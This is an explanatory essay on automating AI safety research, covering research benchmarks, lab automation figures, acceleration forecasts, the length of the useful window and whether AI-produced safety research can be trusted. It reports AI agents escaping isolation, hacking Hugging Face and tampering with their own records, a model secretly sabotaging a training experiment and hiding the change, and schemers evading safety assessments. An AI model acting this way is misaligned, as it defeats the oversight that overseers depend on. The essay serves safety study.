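Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was more than noise. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical experiments, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A safety researcher with this habit might report that a method had reduced deception when the score had only changed by chance.

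Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model label 540 of the final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. It found no case of a model inventing anything, in the sense of using a component absent from the existing literature. The human experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known components, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% modified a component. The finding is therefore weak evidence that people are still better than models at invention, and stronger evidence that forty hours on one chip is a poor setting for it.

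In the TasteVal variant most relevant to safety, the models did not know how their work would be scored, so they had to guess what mattered and build their own tests. On four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts had not faced the same handicap, so the lower figure probably understates the model's ability. But the tasks still had a correct score, hidden from the models, whereas much safety research consists of fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which competent judges may disagree.

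TasteVal doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on. Anthropic has tried to measure something between that choice and what TasteVal does test, which is how well Claude picks the next step in a research session. It used 129 moments from real sessions at which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. Various Claude models saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step, and another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the suggestions. By April, the best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice at 64% of these moments, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. So as of April, Claude could often improve on a researcher's bad choices, but it would have been a poor replacement for a researcher whose work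 was going well.

### What the company figures measure

Experiments show what AI can do under particular conditions. AI companies also publish figures on what it does in their everyday research, but these figures are easy to misread.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented an index of how much AI research and development AI itself performs. The index uses a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*). At the "AI collaborates" level, AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. Where AI "leads", it can do most of the task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. As of August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was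 at "AI collaborates" or above. Anthropic found no measured part of its research in which Claude was fully autonomous.

To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude judged the level of automation. The 26% is therefore an AI model's estimate of the share of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work that Claude leads. It does not mean that AI has replaced 26% of researchers' time or made research 26% faster.

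A further objection, raised by a commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that figures for AI's share of the work ignore how AI changes what work a company does. For example, in April Anthropic's Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them, but Anthropic lists them among the work that would not otherwise have been done. The fixes therefore increase AI's share of the work without saving anyone four years.

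Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that a true fourfold gain would be large enough to radically change forecasts of AI progress, and that better measurements would be hard but possible to get.

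At OpenAI, agents ran for 5.7 workdays per human workday in November, up from 3.1 in August, but running time is a poor guide to how much human work they replace. Success rates are more informative. Citing rates OpenAI published in November, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models). Longer tasks needed more human help. According to OpenAI's September figures, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

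Outsiders can seldom check such numbers. METR's evaluators had access to internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what they had found most informative. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, AI still cannot make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

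The biggest gap in the evidence on safety research is that Anthropic has published its automation levels only as totals. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such totals can hide a line of research in which AI already leads every task. They could also hide a large difference between safety and capabilities research. A 26% average could mean that Claude leads a third of capabilities research and almost none of safety research, or the reverse.

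### Does AI speed up safety research as much as capabilities research?

One forecaster has tried to work out in what order different areas of AI research will become ten times as fast as they are today. The forecaster compared five areas of capabilities research with five areas of safety research:

- interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models
- alignment theory
- scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI on work that people cannot easily judge
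- AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from systems that are trying to cause it
- tests for dangerous capabilities

Each area received ratings from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher numbers meaning that AI can speed the area up more easily. The average ratings within each group are as follows.

| Factor | Weight | Safety research | Capabilities research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
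| More need for labour than for compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| More engineering than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Commercial incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Little danger from scheming | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Plenty of data to learn from | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |

The weighted average was 6.45 for capabilities research and 5.21 for safety research. Four of the five capabilities areas scored higher than every safety area, so the forecaster concluded that most capabilities research would reach a tenfold speed-up first. The exception was better algorithms for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, where progress depends heavily on compute. Alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04, because it relies on insight and progress is hard to recognize.

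The strongest argument that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research is that its progress is harder to measure. Researchers can see whether training has become cheaper, but after trying to make a model safer, they may see only that it has stopped misbehaving in the places where people look. Chan and colleagues also point out that an AI system that hides its misbehaviour makes it difficult to know whether safety has improved. The main argument on the other side is that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, as Anthropic noted when it published its index, according to IT之家. This matters because extra labour achieves little if everyone is waiting for a large training run to finish.

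The numbers themselves are weak evidence. The forecaster spent about a week on the project, skimmed a sample of papers in each area, and averaged personal judgements with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The result also depends on two large factors that nearly cancel out. Doubling the weight on compute would shrink capabilities research's lead from 1.24 points to 0.14. Nobody knows how much calendar time a point represents, so even if the ranking is correct, the delay might be a month or several years.

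One critic replied that the AI systems doing the research might well not be scheming, in which case safety research could keep pace with capabilities research. The forecaster answered that the conclusion holds without the scheming factor. It does hold in the scores, although removing the factor cuts the lead to about 0.94.

The critic also expected capabilities research to have its own problem with slow feedback. Once AI systems can do tasks that take a week, it may take weeks to find out whether a new system is better than the last one, unless researchers find a quick substitute for the full test. Many safety experiments could still use tasks lasting minutes or hours. Chen and colleagues, however, worry that the most important alignment failures may show up only after agents have worked for days, and that seeing them reliably may take many long runs. They therefore think alignment could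 improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

Safety and capabilities research will both probably need quick tests that stand in for slow ones. If a quick test is wrong, a capabilities researcher wastes some compute and finds out when the finished system performs badly, but a safety researcher may find out from an accident or not at all. A quick test is therefore less useful for safety research, even if it is equally accurate.

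### Evidence from safety problems with good tests

The work by Chen and colleagues is the best evidence against the forecast. Deception and sycophancy are real safety problems, yet agents could work on them as they do on making code faster, by trying a change, reading the score and trying again. Almost all of the predicted delay comes from assuming that safety is hard to measure. If safety research in general had feedback as clear as that of capabilities research, the forecaster's two averages would differ by only 0.06 points.

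People can change that to some extent by building better tests. Some safety work also benefits from quantity, which even mediocre AI labour can supply. For instance, researchers can test a monitor that looks for sabotage on many examples of an AI system inserting a hidden flaw into code. The examples help even if most of them would fool only an amateur.

But Chen and colleagues picked failures that already had public benchmarks, and they accept that their results may not extend to research that people find hard to supervise. When a failure is new, or was too rare in earlier models for anyone to have written a test, agents have no way to measure their progress. The overall speedup therefore depends on how much of safety research is like the ten failures. Even if AI could do all the measurable work instantly, safety research as a whole would become ten times as fast only if measurable work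 made up at least 90% of it.

The existing experiments also don't show whether AI is speeding up safety or capabilities research more. On a standard capabilities task at Anthropic, making a small model's training code run faster, Claude achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was. Wen and colleagues published their safety result in April 2026 too, but there is no common measure for comparing it with the coding speedup.

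A proper comparison would have to measure safety and capabilities research in the same way. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking AI's role in AI research, and three are particularly suited to this. Companies could test each new model on a set of safety research tasks and a set of capabilities research tasks, and see where AI improves faster. They could run trials in which people alone, AI alone and mixed teams attempt both kinds of task. Or they could ask their staff how much AI helps them and compare the answers of safety teams with those of other teams, such as pre-training.

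Chan and colleagues recommend starting with the tests and the surveys, because the trials are expensive and their results are hard to compare from year to year as participants change. The tests need work first, since most existing ones cover software engineering and few resemble safety research. The surveys could begin immediately, and a company that already polls its researchers, as Anthropic does, would only have to report the answers by team.

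Survey answers could still mislead, because people misjudge how much AI helps them. A safety team might also report a large speed-up partly because it had moved towards problems that AI is good at. The survey would then show safety research keeping pace while the team's hardest problems received less attention. Asking researchers what they had stopped working on, as well as how much faster they had become, would help catch this.

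## How long will the period of useful AI help last?

Serious estimates of how long this period will last range from a few months to several years. The length depends mostly on how fast AI progresses once AI does much of the research. Progress has already sped up, at least at Anthropic.

### What opens and closes the window

Forecasters usually give a date for some milestone, such as the start of takeoff. That date is a poor guide to how long the period of useful AI help will last. Two people could both expect takeoff to begin in 2028, while one expects four months of useful help and the other four years.

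People can also move each end of the window separately. It opens earlier if companies make AI good at safety research sooner, and it closes later if they strengthen security and monitoring. It opens at different times for different problems. Agents can already work on failures that have good tests, but they may become useful for fuzzy tasks only shortly before the window closes.

Ajeya Cotra, who works on risk assessment at METR, calls this period "crunch time" and thinks it might last a year or less, but possibly several years. In an early 2026 interview, Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, she said that AI better than the best human experts at all remote computer work would probably arrive in the early 2030s. She thought such AI might run the robots and factories that make its own chips within another year or two. The main reason to expect a short period is that she considers it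 quite plausible that no insurmountable bottleneck will stop automation from compounding.

The same interview also contains a reason to expect a longer period. Better software is only one of the feedback loops that Cotra describes. AI also depends on chips, which come from factories full of machines that other machines made. If software improvements run out while people can still correct AI, people gain the time it takes to speed up that whole chain.

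Since then her outlook has become more urgent. In November, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the current acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence within a year.

### Why fivefold labour gives only twofold progress

AI research needs both labour and compute for experiments. If researchers work five times as fast but have no more chips, they will spend much of their time waiting for results.

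Redwood Research has a simple formula for this. It starts from what it calls serial labour acceleration. A company has an acceleration of 4 if it would do equally well without AI but with every employee working four times as fast at everything, including meetings. Then:

speed of algorithmic research = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in experiment compute)^0.45

Redwood Research also assumes that about two thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms and one third from larger training runs, which faster staff do nothing to enlarge. So:

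speed of AI progress = 2/3 × speed of algorithmic research + 1/3

With experiment compute held fixed, the formula gives these results.

| Labour speed-up | Speed of algorithmic research | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 6.5 | 4.7 |

Redwood Research gave the 1.55 in the top row as a low-confidence guess for Anthropic, in response to the survey in which staff estimated their gain at fourfold. Doubling the pace of progress takes a labour speed-up of about 5.3.

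That figure is very sensitive to the exponents. Redwood Research considers labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, which would mean that doubling progress requires a speed-up of 3.7 times or 21 times, respectively. The forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, implies about 8 times. Anthropic wrote that doubling progress would require roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, which would mean about 40 times if its fourfold figure measured the same thing. Redwood Research doubts this, and thinks a 40-fold speed-up would far more than double progress.

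The number of AI workers is an even worse guide. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) that OpenAI can generate each day by the about 500,000 that a model produces in a day's worth of research. But those researchers would share one company's chips for their experiments, and many would duplicate one another's work. A company gains much less from having ten times as many researchers than from having researchers who work ten times as fast.

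How tightly compute limits progress depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. In data on hiring and computing costs at four AI companies between 2014 and 2024, labour appears to substitute easily for compute if compute is measured as a raw amount, but hardly at all if it is measured as the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. In the second case, adding many more AI researchers would achieve little without more chips. The data involve a lot of guesswork, so neither result deserves much confidence. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small models to large ones and may get better at it.

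A tight compute limit would be good for safety research, because it would slow capabilities research more. Suppose AI speeds up labour 5.3 times in both fields, but safety research depends less on compute and has a labour exponent of 0.7. Safety research would then go about 3.2 times as fast, while the pace of overall AI progress doubled. This assumes that AI helps equally with both kinds of labour, which nobody has shown.

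### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A one-time doubling of the pace would halve the period of useful AI help, and a self-reinforcing speed-up could shorten it much further. Economists describe the difference using r, the returns to research effort. Research gets harder as people find the easy improvements, but each improvement also adds to the AI workforce. Progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1, because the workforce grows fast enough to outpace the increasing difficulty, and slows if r is below 1.

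Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They then calculate how quickly progress would speed up if AI did all of the research and nothing else held it back. At present, better software halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability about every 4.5 months. On their averaged estimates, each further halving would take 76% as long as the one before. After nine halvings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

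The 17-month estimate is based on full automation from the first day, and the estimates of r are uncertain. For two of the three areas, the 90% range includes values below 1, which would not produce sustained acceleration. The data also come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from more chips.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of improvement that r combines. AI can become capable of more research tasks, or it can do the tasks it already performs with less compute. In his model, acceleration with fixed compute and human labour sustains itself only if both kinds of improvement are fast enough, and faster progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other. He finds that capability is probably improving fast enough, but efficiency is borderline. The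 acceleration sustains itself in 49% of his simulations, so the outcome is very uncertain. Better data on efficiency would help a lot, since efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty.

The model that puts the tenfold point at 17 months also reaches infinite progress less than two months later, because infinitely many halvings fit into about 19 months if each takes 76% as long as the last. Nobody expects that to happen. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) explains that the equations leave out the time each trip around the feedback loop takes, which he calls the generation time. Someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one.

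Suppose the first generation takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on. All of them finish within four years, however many there are. But if every generation takes at least a month, at most twelve can finish in a year, and progress stays finite no matter how much each one adds. Ord proves that capability can rise without limit by a fixed date only if generation times fall towards zero quickly enough. He thinks this is highly unlikely. Making better chipmaking machines takes decades, and designing a better first stage of training takes months. Some loops take seconds, such as an agent rewriting the software around it, but they cover only a small part of what makes AI better.

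Ord therefore finds it plausible that progress would climb from its human pace to a much faster machine pace, stay there for a while and eventually level off. Growth can be explosive without heading for infinity, so his paper doesn't conclude that an intelligence explosion is unlikely. In July he went further, telling the podcast host Rob Wiblin that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an explosion, although he still found one credible. Interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) show that AI researchers disagree about this too.

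The window could be short even without runaway progress. Ord gives the example of a steady tenfold speed-up, which would deliver a decade of progress every year. If the window covers capability gains that would have taken two years at the old pace, it would last about ten weeks.

Slow generations would also give people few chances during the window to learn from one generation before they had to deal with the next. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. A four-month window might therefore contain only one new model trained from scratch, with the remaining gains coming from further training of existing models.

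### Evidence that progress has sped up

The best evidence on the current pace comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, compute and headcount.

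Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the main measure, an index that combines many benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. They tentatively guess that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably contributed more in late 2025. They found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

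When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. AI may also be speeding up some companies more than others. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of its code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, credited recursive self-improvement with part of the lab's recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless things changed quickly or he used the term loosely.

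The METR finding surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looks only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. That argument no longer works once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

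Anthropic's safety policy sets a formal threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which is twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a lot but had not yet doubled the pace. It was less certain in the confidential report that METR read. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that report was just below a twofold speedup, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought the threshold might already have been crossed. Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed it.

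These findings have shortened many people's forecasts. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and got nearly full automation of its research by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that its contributors now all think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down by a lot. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. If both happen in 2027, they will be less than a year apart. The period of useful AI help could be somewhat longer than that, because AI can do a large part of safety research before it can replace the best researchers.

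Even without further acceleration, a doubled pace would halve the window. A window that would have lasted two years at the old pace lasts about 18 months at 1.3 times that pace, 12 months at twice, 8 months at three times, and 4 months at six times. However, METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, and AI may become hard to correct because of abilities that benchmarks measure badly, such as long-term planning or persuasion, so the window could be longer or shorter than the benchmark trend suggests.

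### Which level of capability needs the most safety work?

A period of AI help of a given length is more useful if it comes before the hardest part of the problem. Some researchers use the term "safety tax" for the effort developers put into safety that could have gone into capabilities. The amount of effort needed to stay safe depends on how capable the system is.

One argument is that this tax peaks with mildly to moderately superhuman AI. Systems about as smart as people have limited means of causing a catastrophe, because they would struggle to gather an independent base of power and a company watching for misbehavior would have a good chance of catching them. By the time anyone builds a vastly superhuman system, earlier systems should have worked out much of the theory of building safe ones. In between, AI is already very dangerous and the theory is still immature. That is also when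 AI is most likely to have automated capabilities research far more thoroughly than safety research, because progress on capabilities is easier to measure.

If this is right, AI starts to help before the peak in safety work, but perhaps not long before. It becomes useful at around the level of a human expert and may stop being useful when it is only moderately superhuman, which is when, on this argument, the most work is needed. Much would then depend on using near-human systems quickly. Their results would have to be good enough to keep the next systems correctable, so that those systems could help with the peak itself.

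Chan and colleagues describe a recent incident that casts doubt on the claim that early systems need little safety work. OpenAI ran roughly 1,200 internal agents on cybersecurity tests and intended to keep them isolated from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of what they had done. The result was far from a catastrophe, but similar agents will be doing safety research, and a flaw that people miss in an early system could carry over into its successors.

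The argument also assumes that very capable AI will be good at questions that nobody can settle by experiment, including what people would want on reflection. One critic put the chance of that at only 30–40% if developers make no special effort to achieve it, even when the AI is trying to do what its users want. If the critic is right, the tax might stay high. Either way, developers can't postpone the safety work that near-human systems need, because those systems come first.

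### What a delay costs

Suppose a safety team needs three months to set up AI researchers and check whether their work is reliable enough to use. The team would have nine useful months left in a twelve-month window, but only one in a four-month window. Shortening the window to a third of its length therefore cuts the useful time to a ninth.

AI will probably improve during the window, so early months may be less useful than later ones. If the amount of research AI can do doubles every three months, a delay at the start loses less of the window's research, as the last column shows.

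| Length of window | Useful time left after a three-month delay | Research lost if AI's output is steady | Research lost if AI's output doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9 months | 25% | 7% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 50% | 33% |
| 4 months | 1 month | 75% | 66% |

Improving AI makes a slow start almost harmless in a long window, but a short window leaves too little time for the improvement to help much, and the team still loses about two thirds of its research. The last column is also too optimistic if safety work builds on itself. A team may need the results of the first three months to safely use the stronger models of the next three. Without those results, it could have far more AI labour and no good way to use it.

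The table also shows roughly how much preparation is worth. Cutting the delay from three months to two raises useful time from nine months to ten in the long window, a gain of 11%. In the four-month window, it doubles useful time from one month to two. If AI's output is steady, slowing takeoff so that the window lasts a month longer gives a safety team the same gains, but being ready a month sooner usually requires much less agreement from other people.

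### Ways to lengthen the window

According to Brinsa, Dario Amodei's first concern when he called on developers to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Each wait is short relative to the scale of that concern, but if a four-month window contains two new models, the waits add up to four weeks, which would double the useful time of a team that had only one month left. The benefit is that large only if the safety team can use each new model during the wait and capabilities research slows substantially when it has to rely on older models.

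Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, want governments to prepare stronger measures. Governments could limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period, or let companies continue only if they monitor their automated research well enough. They could also arrange with data centres to pause particular research workloads in an emergency. These rules would have to exist before the window opened, since ordinary policymaking would then be too slow. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, which would give outsiders some warning that the feedback loop was getting faster.

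A common objection to slowing down is that anyone who does so alone will fall behind. Rules could bind everyone, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a government could use badly written rules to hold back every company except the one it favours. Slower progress would also delay cures and other benefits, and people would die of diseases that AI might have helped to treat.

A pause can even shorten the window that follows it, because companies could keep buying chips while research stood still. If they doubled their experiment compute, Redwood Research's formula implies that algorithmic research would resume about 37% faster with the same labour. Ord raises this problem in his interview with Wiblin and adds that many developers might crowd just below the forbidden level, ready to race once the restriction ended. He still favours a moratorium on superintelligence, which would last until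 society found a good case for lifting it, rather than ending by default as a pause does. He thinks a long moratorium could come to seem normal and discourage speculative investment, and that governments could control the build-up of chips by restricting the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment.

Rival countries would also need to check that the others were complying. Ord thinks people give up on finding ways to do this too quickly, often after less than a day's thought. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their fleets of nuclear bombers, and someone suggested sawing them in half and leaving the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. Countries could similarly destroy matching numbers of AI chips. But it took years of thought and a political shift before anyone would accept destroying working bombers, and a short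 window would leave little time for either.

Developers can also lengthen this period without slowing down by keeping their models' written reasoning readable. Ord thinks a technique that greatly increased capability but made this reasoning unreadable might be among the most harmful research ever done. Because even one company could be tempted by such a trade, he wants the field to regard it as deeply wrong, much as scientists came to regard human cloning.

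## Can safety research done by AI be trusted?

People have good reason to trust AI's safety research when an experiment or a proof would expose a mistake, but much less reason to trust AI's judgment of whether a new AI system is safe, because nobody can fully check that judgment before acting on it. Agents in 2026 still cheat and misreport their work under some conditions, and people read very little of it.

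### Three ways the research could fail

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how a plan to automate alignment research might go wrong. The AI could sabotage the research. AI and people could realize that they had failed to find a solution. Or the research could look convincing but be wrong.

An AI model can sabotage research without a long-term plan, simply because it objects to an experiment. Anthropic has published simulated cases in which models secretly did this at an AI lab. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro was supposed to suppress part of another model's internal activity during training. It replaced the relevant numbers with zeros, let the run appear successful, and admitted the change only when asked directly. Developers can limit the damage by restricting what an untrusted AI system can do and monitoring its actions.

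Failed safety research is least dangerous when people know it has failed, because they can still decide not to build the next system. A company that feared its rivals might build it anyway, but the failure would at least be evidence of danger. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith counts such evidence as a benefit of automation even if no solution is ever found.

Convincing but mistaken safety research is worse than research with obvious flaws, because nobody knows there is a reason to stop. It can also clear a scheming system for use, and that system may then help to build and test the next one, which would give it a chance to sabotage the work.

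### Why checking is the hard part

Carlsmith thinks the central difficulty is evaluating the research, even when the AI systems are not scheming. If developers can tell good research from bad, they can use that judgement to train the AI and correct it when it goes wrong. Otherwise, they may get research that confirms their own biases or that they don't know how to interpret.

Reviewers can check a piece of work directly or check the process that produced it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can work through the equations or ask who wrote it and how other physicists reviewed it. In practice, most checking combines the two. A manager who reads an employee's code will catch many honest mistakes but may miss a bug the employee hid on purpose, so the review works only if the manager also has reason to think the employee is honest.

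Reviewers usually have grounds for trusting a human colleague. They have less evidence that an AI system is trustworthy, so they need to be better at judging its work.

How well people can check an AI's safety research depends on the kind of research. Some research aims to raise a number, such as a benchmark score, and anyone can see whether it went up. Ordinary science is harder to judge, but scientists have a good record at it because experiments and mathematics expose many mistakes. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, people can judge the work only by thinking and arguing about it, and they often never agree. Research is conceptual in this sense only if there is no better way to check it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count because it made predictions that other people could test.

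Alignment research includes several kinds of work. Reducing how often a model deceives users in a test is close to improving a measurable score, and studying what happens inside a model is close to ordinary science. Imagining new ways a system might fail, or deciding whether all the evidence together shows that it is safe, is conceptual work.

### Starting with experiments

Carlsmith would put the most hope in automating experimental research first, because its results are easier to check and experiments on AI models run at computer speed, while a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. He is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP, an AI system as good at alignment research as the best human researchers, mainly requires a lot more of the experimental work people already do.

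A large supply of AI experimenters could test the methods people would use to judge conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields, who cannot judge string theory themselves, can use the system to arrive at those results. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. If a method repeatedly helps people reach answers that somebody else already knows, there is some reason to use it on open questions.

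AI experimenters could also study how far good behaviour carries over from one kind of problem to another. Suppose people can judge work on problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train an AI system on the first level and check whether it does honest, competent work on the second. If it does, across many subjects and training methods, they have some evidence that it will do so on the third. Research into the system's internal workings might add evidence by showing what it is trying to do.

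The weak point is the jump to the third level. Difficulty 3 may differ from difficulty 2 in some way that matters, and by assumption nobody can check the answers to find out. A scheming system would make the jump much riskier, because it could behave well on every problem that people can judge and badly on the others. It could also withhold its best ideas, and people would not discover this by checking the work it handed over.

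In 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that current models were scheming, and plausible that the first AI able to do top-level alignment research wouldn't scheme either. If it does, he would consider using it temporarily for research that people can check very thoroughly, mainly to find a way to rule out scheming. He finds even this frightening and would look for another plan first.

### How each model would certify the next

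In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise, many copies of the current AI system, Agent N, work with people on ways to align its successor, Agent N+1. Together they produce a safety assessment, which here means an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the company puts Agent N+1 to work, and it helps to assess Agent N+2. The hope is that each step is small enough for one agent to manage the next.

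People have to establish that the first agent in the chain is not scheming, with no earlier agent to help them. When they assess Agent N+1, they have to check for scheming and also determine whether they will be able to judge its research well enough to assess Agent N+2.

Small risks add up along such a chain. As an invented example, suppose a scheming agent has a 5% chance of getting through at each generation. Over six generations, the chance that at least one gets through is about 26%.

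People do less of the work as the chain grows. At first, agents run experiments while people choose the targets and interpret the results. Later, agents devise the measures of success and write the safety assessments, and people read their reports, roughly as a funder reads reports from its grantees.

Much of the work handed to the agents is fuzzy, meaning that it has no clear test of success. This is a problem when human judgement of a task is consistently wrong, because an AI system that learns from that judgement will learn the same mistakes, and a second human opinion may not reveal them. Not all fuzzy tasks have this problem. For example, people agree on whether a picture shows a bus, even though it is hard to write down exactly how they can tell.

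A safety assessment depends on at least two tasks of this kind. The first is judging how well a measurement, such as a system's honesty in a test, predicts the behaviour researchers care about. They rely on such measurements because they can't put a possibly dangerous system in charge of something important just to see whether it misbehaves. The second is combining many such results into one probability, which requires knowing how likely the results are to be wrong for the same reason.

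Scientists often correct bad judgements by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, but physicists abandoned the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research can't rely on this process, because an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead people to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Their argument is most convincing for very capable systems. While people can still correct an AI system, they can survive some mistakes and learn from them, so they may catch errors about the chain's early agents in time.

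### Ten studies with one blind spot

Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N writes ten papers, each with evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If all ten assume the same mistaken theory of why AI agents behave as they do, the papers are much weaker evidence than they seem, even if every experiment was sound.

As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 20% chance that Agent N+1 has a serious flaw. Each study misses such a flaw 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm. All ten studies find nothing.

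If the studies make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten would miss a flaw is 0.3 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 6 in a million. The chance that the agent is flawed falls from 20% to about 1.5 in a million. If all ten share one blind spot, they miss the same flaws, and the chance that they all miss is still 30%. Then:

chance of a flaw = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%

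One study would have given the same 7%, so the other nine added nothing. The table also includes an intermediate case with a 10% chance that the flaw lies in a blind spot shared by all ten studies. Otherwise, their mistakes are independent.

| How the studies' mistakes are related | Chance that all ten miss a flaw | Chance of a flaw after ten clean results |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0006% | 0.00015% |
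| 10% chance of a shared blind spot | 10% | 2.4% |
| One blind spot shared by all | 30% | 7% |

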